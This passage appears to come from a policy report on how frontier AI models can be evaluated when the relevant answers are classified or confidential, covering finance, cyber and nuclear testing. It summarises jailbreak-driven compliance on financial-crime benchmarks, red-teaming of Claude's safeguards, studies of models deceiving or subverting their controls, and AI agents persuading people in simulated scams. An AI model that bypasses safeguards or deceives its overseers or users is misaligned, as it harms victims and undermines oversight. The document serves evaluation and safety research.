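The government may also be publishing less from its unclassified tests. Senator Budd wrote in June about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was only partial. But if it can publish results only for some models, outsiders will have fewer public scores to compare with the NSA's decisions.

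### Outside assessors at research centres

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors, so that the test can be checked without being made public. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. Liu names four candidates: a national security centre run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity, which should limit the cost.

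Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorise them. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could at least find out whether it qualifies.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government rather than on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage. These relationships do help with speed and access, but they weaken the centres' independence, particularly as the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre may hesitate to tell its main customer that the test is wrong, and its staff may share the assumptions that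 led to the error.

Even so, the proposal would be clearly better than having no assessor. Many errors in tests are mundane, such as a misconfigured machine or grading software that accepts a wrong result, and a competent engineer can spot those without being fully independent. The proposal would help less with a badly chosen threshold, because setting one requires judging how much risk is acceptable. The public would still have to trust the assessors unless the assessors could publish some of their conclusions.

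### What a designation tells a developer or the public

A developer can learn something about the secret threshold from which of its models the NSA designates. Suppose three of its models score 40, 60 and 80 on its own hacking test, and the NSA designates only the last. If the two tests rank models in the same order and the NSA hasn't moved the threshold, the threshold corresponds to a score between 60 and 80 on the developer's test. Each new model that scores within that range narrows it. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold much less from a company that releases many models than from a newcomer, and the company with many models also has more reason to aim just below it.

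A developer can't learn from a designation alone what to fix. The order doesn't require the NSA to explain whether a model is good at finding software flaws, moving through a network or avoiding detection, and each would call for different safeguards. A developer that believes the NSA has made a mistake also can't rely on the order in court, because under section 5(c) it creates no enforceable rights.

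For the public, the meaning of a designation depends on where the threshold is. The table compares two thresholds, using invented numbers and assuming that half of all new models are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous models designated | Safe models designated | Chance that a designated model is dangerous | Chance that an undesignated model is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 80% | 55% | 5% |
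| High | 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |

An outsider who doesn't know which threshold the NSA uses can't tell how much a model's designation, or lack of one, should worry them. If the threshold is low, a designation is only weak evidence of danger, while the lack of one is very reassuring. A designation is alarming if the threshold is high, but an undesignated model then still has about a one in three chance of being dangerous.

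The public often won't know whether a model has a designation, because the government has published no list of covered models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers. If a company releases a model without mentioning a review, the NSA may have tested it and found it below the threshold, or the company may never have submitted it. Open models are outside the framework, although the NSA can download and test them without permission.

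## Finance: records held by banks and supervisors

The rules of finance are public, and so are many court judgments that describe how people broke them. A model can therefore learn a good deal about financial crime from the open literature. Outsiders can't see how often such crimes succeed, because banks and their supervisors hold most of the relevant records and keep them confidential to protect customers, investigations and the banks themselves. Secrecy in finance therefore probably limits what an evaluator can find out more than what a model can learn.

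### Confidential reports and examinations

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days, if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (title 31, section 1020.320) forbids the bank to disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence. If someone subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and cite the underlying statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2). Government bodies may disclose reports only as part of their official duties.

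The ban on revealing which payments a bank has reported as suspicious doesn't cover the transactions themselves, so it would not stop a bank from showing an evaluator its payment data, although privacy law might. But the evaluator would not learn which payments the bank had reported, and an answer key would need that information.

Supervisors' findings about banks are also confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 12, part 261) define examination reports and supervisory correspondence as "confidential supervisory information". Section 261.4 bars the Fed's staff from giving nonpublic information to outsiders unless the rules or some other authority allow it.

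The OCC (2026), the agency that supervises US national banks, proposed in August to relax its version of these rules. Banks currently need its approval to share most examination findings. The proposal would let them do so without approval in six situations, such as negotiating a merger or hiring a senior executive. The OCC would still decide other requests case by case, so someone testing an AI model would probably have to ask. The agency thinks the current rules give confidentiality too much weight, but it warns that uncontrolled disclosure could frighten customers and even lead to bank runs.

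Financial firms own their fraud controls and trading data. A bank could share some of this material with an evaluator under contract, but it has little reason to let anyone publish it, because criminals would read it too.

### Who knows whether a crime succeeded

Fraud against individuals is the easiest financial crime to measure, because the victim usually finds out. The victim's bank can see the payment, and the criminal knows how many other people refused. Outsiders mostly see complaints, and some victims are presumably too embarrassed to complain. A public test can replace the victim with a volunteer or another AI model, and the payment with a harmless action.

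Banks report suspected money laundering, but they may never learn whether their suspicions were correct. Even an evaluator who could read every report would not see the cases that banks missed. If an AI model made launderers much harder to detect, banks might file fewer reports, which could look like a drop in crime. Public tests can't observe real laundering, so the available benchmarks check whether a model refuses to help with it.

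In cases of market manipulation, anyone can see the prices, but exchanges, brokers and regulators hold the records of who placed each order. Even they may struggle to establish what a trader intended, or what the price would have been without the trader's orders. A court may settle the facts years later. Public benchmarks again rely on refusals, which don't show whether a model's advice would move a price or escape notice.

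### OpenAI's simulated victim

In February 2025, OpenAI tested its deep research model on MakeMePay, a simulated fraud in which two models hold a conversation. One is instructed to act as a con artist and obtain a payment. The other, always OpenAI's GPT-4o, is told that it has just received $100 and should be rational about how to use it. OpenAI reports that deep research obtained a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations.

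If the conversations were independent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but this precision applies only to GPT-4o. Running more conversations would not make the figure more informative about people. The 36% could be too high for real victims, who would be giving away real rather than imaginary money and could become suspicious overnight or ask a relative for advice. It could also be too low, because real victims may be lonely or frightened, and a scammer may have spent months gaining their trust.

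The test also has no human con artist for comparison, so it doesn't measure uplift. It is more useful for comparing how models perform against the same simulated victim, although the ranking may change with the task. In another OpenAI game, the model has to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword. OpenAI's deep research succeeded 24% of the time, and its o3-mini model 62%. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion because real-world risk also depends on how people receive messages over time.

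### Studies with human participants

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals build an emotional relationship with someone before drawing them into a fake investment. They recruited 22 people, mostly from a university, to text two partners for a week. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training.

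On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a payment. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI agent (P = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

If all 22 people received both requests, these percentages correspond to about ten and four people. With so few participants, the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI agent's, a standard test for paired data gives P ≈ 0.03. If one person installed only the human's app, it gives P ≈ 0.07. The AI agent's app was a productivity app and the human's was a puzzle game, which may also account for some of the gap.

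Installing a free app is a much smaller decision than handing over savings, and participants may have assumed that a university study wouldn't hurt them. They also had to keep talking to both partners, whereas a real target can stop replying. But a week is short compared with a real scam, and the researchers think criminals' usual targets may be more vulnerable than their participants. The researchers treat the 46% as a measure of trust, not a prediction of financial loss.

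The study measures whether a model can replace a scammer. It does not measure uplift as a biologist would, because no human partner had a model's help. Replacement matters a great deal in this crime. The researchers interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking, and found that 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 worked on contacting targets and gaining their trust. The interviews also provided rare first-hand evidence that some criminal groups already use language models.

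Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access, is easier to study because a single message may be enough. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written phishing messages with four increasing levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. Participants rated how convincing the messages were and said what they would do. They knew the messages were simulated, so their answers can be used to compare messages, but the survey was not designed to estimate how many people would be deceived in a real inbox.

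### Benchmarks that measure refusal

*FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the recent financial-crime benchmarks. It has 1,881 requests in English and Chinese, covering 11 types of crime, including money laundering and market manipulation, and three types of ethical violation. The researchers based many on public court judgments and adapted others from mock professional exams and earlier benchmarks. Finance students checked the requests.

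General-purpose models almost never complied with the plain requests, but the researchers had kept only requests that Qwen2.5, one of the six models tested, consistently refused. Qwen2.5's low compliance was therefore largely guaranteed, and the selection probably lowered compliance in similar models too. When the researchers used known techniques for getting past refusals, the models' average compliance with the English requests about crime ranged from 32% to 94%. All six models were fairly small, so these rates may not apply to current frontier models.

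Another AI model graded whether each response fully answered the request, and its grades matched those of human reviewers 93.6% of the time. Nobody checked whether a plan for laundering money would have worked, so a model that gives complete but useless advice may get the same score as one that gives expert advice. The court judgments could not fully settle whether a plan would have worked, because they describe people who were caught.

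Other benchmarks have similar limits. *FinTrust* (2025) uses 1,000 prompts about illegal financial activities, all written by GPT-4.1, so they reflect a model's prediction of what criminals ask. The benchmark in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) has 989 prompts, but only 29 each on money laundering and market manipulation. If a model refused all 29 on one subject, it could still comply with nearly 10% of similar requests (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

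Refusal tests also work best when a request is obviously criminal. Gressel and colleagues found that three commercial content filters detected none of their simulated romance-baiting conversations, because friendly conversation is harmless by itself. A benchmark of requests that a model already classifies as harmful would miss this kind of misuse.

### Secret tests of live banks

Financial supervisors already run realistic tests, but of banks rather than AI models. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a programme that UK regulators have used since 2014. A bank hires one independent company to work out who might attack it and how, and another to simulate an attack on its live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. The regulator oversees it and normally receives the results unredacted.

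The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) is a public summary of the findings from 13 assessments, and it doesn't name any firm. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. At some firms, staff were susceptible to deception or help desks did not properly check who was calling. The summary doesn't give the share of employees who were deceived or how quickly defenders noticed, which are the figures an AI evaluator would most want.

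In Europe, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a similar test. The bank's security team doesn't know that the attack is a simulation, and the bank neither passes nor fails. Because the tests are expensive, banks normally wait three years between them. Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now require the most significant banks to undergo such testing at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

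These programmes include the working defenders that AISI's practice networks lacked, and employees who haven't volunteered for a phishing survey. But they don't compare attackers who have a model with attackers who don't, so even the confidential results may contain no measure of uplift. The results also go out of date, because at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber capabilities would double seven or eight times between two tests of the same bank.

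### Regulators' statements in 2026

Regulators paid much more attention to frontier AI in 2026, mainly because of cyberattacks. In April, a group convened by the Bank of England discussed Anthropic's Mythos model and said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The following month, the Bank, the UK Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, warned that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed. They told firms to strengthen their defences but announced no tests of the models.

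The warnings continued in the summer. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) covers reports by the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of the risks of frontier AI on behalf of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey called cyber risk from these models the "most immediate concern". Bailey also asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once.

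Yong (2026) argues in *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack, but also help defenders. The Financial Stability Board has consulted on good practice for financial firms' own use of AI. The US Treasury has a role in Executive Order 14409, whose benchmark is also about cyber.

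This emphasis is understandable, since a cyberattack could stop many banks from working at once. But cyber is the part of financial risk that outsiders can already test fairly well. Supervisors have an advantage where public evidence is weakest, such as in money laundering, because they can see confidential records from many banks.

### Finance in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's safety framework has no separate category for finance. In February 2025 its four categories were cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The MakeMePay test came under persuasion, and some of the autonomy tests were software tasks related to fraud. The April update dropped persuasion from the tracked risks, which left cybersecurity as the main category relevant to banks.

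The company's later Frontier Governance Framework sets a $1 billion threshold for damage from a single incident. An attack on a large payment system could reach it. A hundred thousand separate frauds averaging $10,000 each would do as much damage, but none would come close to the threshold.

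## Who can evaluate when the answers are classified

The government controls who may see nuclear secrets, so an AI company can't choose to show them to an evaluator, as a bank can with some of its confidential records. No organisation clearly has all four things an evaluator needs: permission to see the secrets, deep access to the model, freedom from pressure by the developer or the government, and permission to publish something that others can use.

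### The US centre and its task force

The main US government body for testing commercial AI models began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The government had renamed it again by October 2026, but its role stayed much the same. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, and NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, both say it leads "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks.

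The centre relies on other agencies for classified knowledge. In November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whose first members included the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, participants came from more than ten agencies by May 2026. TRAINS covers subjects including nuclear security and conventional military capabilities. In principle, this makes it the best-placed evaluator in the country for secret fields. But when NIST (2026) described the centre's national security tests to an advisory committee in March, it listed only cyber, chemical and biological ones.

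Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the centre in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is necessary for questions about nuclear secrets.

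The public gains less from the agreements. Under the terms NIST summarised in March, the centre and the companies share results confidentially, and the task force passes its findings to partners in the national security community. As *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* points out, the administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements, and the task force hasn't named its benchmarks.

The centre is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Axios reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June Senator Budd wrote about the pause in the centre's public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst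 Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the pause was to last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409.

All the model assessments NIST has listed since then are of Chinese models. Anyone can download these models, so the centre owes their developers no confidentiality. The centre can also still publish methods, and is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift. From a public method, outsiders could at least learn how a good secret test ought to work.

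### Hiring a company to write the test

In October 2026 the centre and the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that partly fills the gap in public chemistry testing. The government chose the subject, and experts selected the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about 30 frontier models were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but these scores are for models working alone.

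Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes the same division of labour for other fields, with contractors building and running the tests and the government interpreting the results. Scale objects that developers currently control what gets tested and disclosed. The objection is sound, though Scale sells evaluations and would benefit from the change.

The contractor model suits chemistry better than nuclear weapons. A contractor without clearances would have the same difficulty OpenAI had with its nuclear questions. A contractor with clearances could write a better test but couldn't publish the questions or explain why the answers were right.

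### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has its own nuclear weapons, so its government has classified knowledge that it doesn't need to request from the United States. As a government body, UK AISI could in principle use some of it. The work listed on AISI's blog covers cyber, chemistry, biology, fraud and many other areas, but includes no evaluation of nuclear risk.

AISI publishes more about named American models, including its cyber results, than its US counterpart now does. The two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024 and published accounts of both tests, so government testing doesn't require complete secrecy. But even AISI doesn't publish everything, and it calls its main public report "just a snapshot" of its work.

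The British institute also depends on developers for early access. Its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and it has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A company that disliked its reports could withdraw that access, although doing so would be embarrassing after several years of cooperation.

### What Anthropic learned from the two institutes

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year in which both institutes tried to defeat the filters that block harmful requests to Claude. They found several kinds of weakness, and in one case Anthropic redesigned the system instead of just blocking the method the testers had used.

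Anthropic's main lesson was that testers find more when they have deeper access. It gave them the filters' live scores, internal documents about the safeguards, and versions of the model with no, partial and full protection. It also found that testers needed time to learn a system before they could find its more complex flaws. The company values different kinds of tester because a public reward scheme brings in many varied reports, while a specialist team is better at finding subtle problems.

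These lessons are harder to apply to classified subjects. A public reward scheme can't ask strangers to look for nuclear secrets. Repeated testing requires moving each new version of a model onto an approved system, and giving testers internal documents requires the company to trust the government with its own secrets. The published examples are also about safeguards, where testers can often see whether an attack got through. They don't show how well either institute can judge a model's answer to a question whose correct answer is classified.

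### Independent evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, but that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Outside evaluators' terms of access improved in the autumn. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September, frontier AI companies promised them employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

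In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

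NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

These agreements work because a company may share its own secrets with anyone it likes, but it has no authority to share the government's. Joining Anthropic doesn't give someone the right to read NNSA's classified findings about Claude, so giving an outsider the same access as an employee doesn't either. Even an evaluator with a security clearance would need official permission to see the findings.

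The assessors at OpenAI also mostly study how models behave, not how much they help someone make a weapon. The LessWrong reviewers wanted an outside review of Anthropic's biology results, which would need an agreement with a different scope.

Access to company secrets could still make a classified test more informative. If Claude fails a question about weapons design, someone who can inspect its training data and safety training can find out why much more easily than NNSA can. The two kinds of evaluator therefore need each other's information, but the published agreements don't provide for exchanging it.

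### Anthropic's tests of targeting and conventional weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic tested models in two areas where armed forces and intelligence agencies keep much of their knowledge secret. The areas were identifying and locating people from scattered information, and writing flight software for simulated weapons (Anthropic, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, 2026).

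Anthropic chose tasks whose outcomes it could observe or set itself, so it didn't need classified answers. For the location tests, it used public photographs and old social media posts that carried a record of where people had made them, and hid that record from the models. To test whether models could link accounts belonging to the same person, it generated fictional people, so it knew the correct links. A simulator supplied the outcomes for the weapons software. Anthropic scored the answers using measurements such as distance from the correct location, so it didn't need a weapons expert to judge each one.

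Claude Mythos Preview's median error on the photographs was 37 km. Anthropic had no human scores for the same pictures, so it compared this with 151 km for the best players of an online geography game, who saw different images and could look around. The comparison is a reasonable sign of expert-level skill but not a proper baseline. In the weapons tests, the best model succeeded in 80% of attempts at the easiest version of one task, while no model could reliably do the hardest versions.

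Anthropic checked for contamination because the posts had been public since 2010. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. No model did better than always guessing New York, so the models had probably not memorised the answers.

The results also bear on whether models provide little uplift when information is public. Anthropic argues that the cost of this kind of search has protected people more than secrecy has, because the data are often free or cheap but analysts' time is expensive. A typical set of fictional posts contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst around two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes. If Anthropic is right, a model could provide a great deal of uplift even in a field where the information was already public.

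The tests can't show how well the software would work against real defences, whose performance governments often classify. Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware, and it did not measure uplift directly. It calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models had no human partner and, in the weapons tests, no internet access. That description is fair for the simulated tasks, but a simulator can be easier than reality in ways that only someone with classified data would notice.

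The post names no classified source and doesn't list anything that Anthropic withheld. The company restricted the location tests to protect the real people in the data, and it remains cautious about running them without those limits. Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and decided what to report, so readers have no independent evaluation. But it also has evidence that governments may lack, because its staff had found real users attempting similar work with Claude. Those attempts are a better reason to take the threat seriously than any simulation.

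### Evaluators in other countries

Most governments have no nuclear weapons programme, so they have no secret answers of their own to test a model against. Countries with such answers can't share them freely, even with an institute in a friendly country, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons.

Evaluators may also be unable to access the model. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using them. Read literally, the ban would have applied to AISI's British staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the ban as chaotic.

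Evaluators without access to a model or to classified information can still review what its developer publishes. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the models' safety document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with documents from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also found worse safety results reported less prominently than a reassuring headline. This kind of review is worthwhile and takes few resources, but it is limited to what the company publishes, so it reveals little about nuclear risk when the safety document contains no nuclear tests.

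Foreign evaluators can test open models as deeply as they like. UK AISI found in July that two recent open models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute without special access can therefore learn roughly what closed models could do about half a year ago, at least in cyber.

Other countries can also contribute knowledge that the nuclear powers lack, such as fluency in their own languages. UK AISI and partner institutes from several countries jointly tested whether AI agents behaved safely in different languages. The agents passed only about 40% of the tests in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, although they did worse in English on some kinds of task.

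The table compares the evaluators, including NNSA and the NSA, on the four conditions.

| Evaluator | Classified answers | Access to the model | Depends on | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US centre and TRAINS | Through member agencies | Unreleased versions, often without safeguards | Developers' consent and the administration | Since June 2026, assessments of Chinese models |
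| NNSA and the NSA | Yes | What developers provide, plus public versions | The administration | Almost no results |
| AISI | Possible through the British government | Unreleased versions | Developers' consent and the British government | Many cyber results, no nuclear ones |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Not under these agreements | The deepest of any outsider, within limits | Developers' consent | Their own findings, after redaction |
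| Anthropic's own testers | Only what agencies share | Full | Their employer | What the company chooses |
| Institutes elsewhere | Only their own government's | Public versions and open models | Developers and US export policy | Most of what they find |

### What a cleared evaluator can pass on

An evaluator cleared to use classified information can't publish the test questions and answers. The simplest alternative is to publish a verdict, such as that a model gives no dangerous nuclear help. Outsiders can't check the verdict, and how much they should learn from it depends on how thorough the test was.

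Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can reveal a weapons secret (the numbers here are invented). If the test would catch 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a reassuring verdict lowers the chance to about 2% (0.02 / 0.82). If the test would catch only 30%, the same verdict lowers it to about 15% (0.14 / 0.94). The outsider sees no difference between the two verdicts. If the verdict is alarming, however, attackers can learn from it which model to try.

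A list of topics reveals more about the test. OpenAI's list of nuclear topics, for instance, showed how little of its harder question set was about developing weapons. A list can also be useful in practice, as NNSA's list of indicators was for Anthropic's classifier. But it doesn't show how well the model did on each topic, and a cleared evaluator may have to leave out the most revealing topics.

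A redacted report can let others check the most, since it may describe the model version, the number of attempts and how the evaluator reached a conclusion. It can also be nearly useless, like the heavily blacked-out pages that officials released about the US testing framework.

METR makes redactions less damaging by telling readers whether the published evidence is enough to support its conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

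A nuclear evaluator could rarely give that assurance, because the redacted parts would usually be the important ones. It could still say so, and report whether it had access to a version of the model without safeguards and how long it spent testing. Apollo Research secured the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Similar facts about a government test would rarely reveal anything about a weapon.

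None of this lets an outsider check a classified answer. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". It wants research centres to examine the classified cyber benchmark. Those centres could read a cleared evaluator's full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports the verdict.
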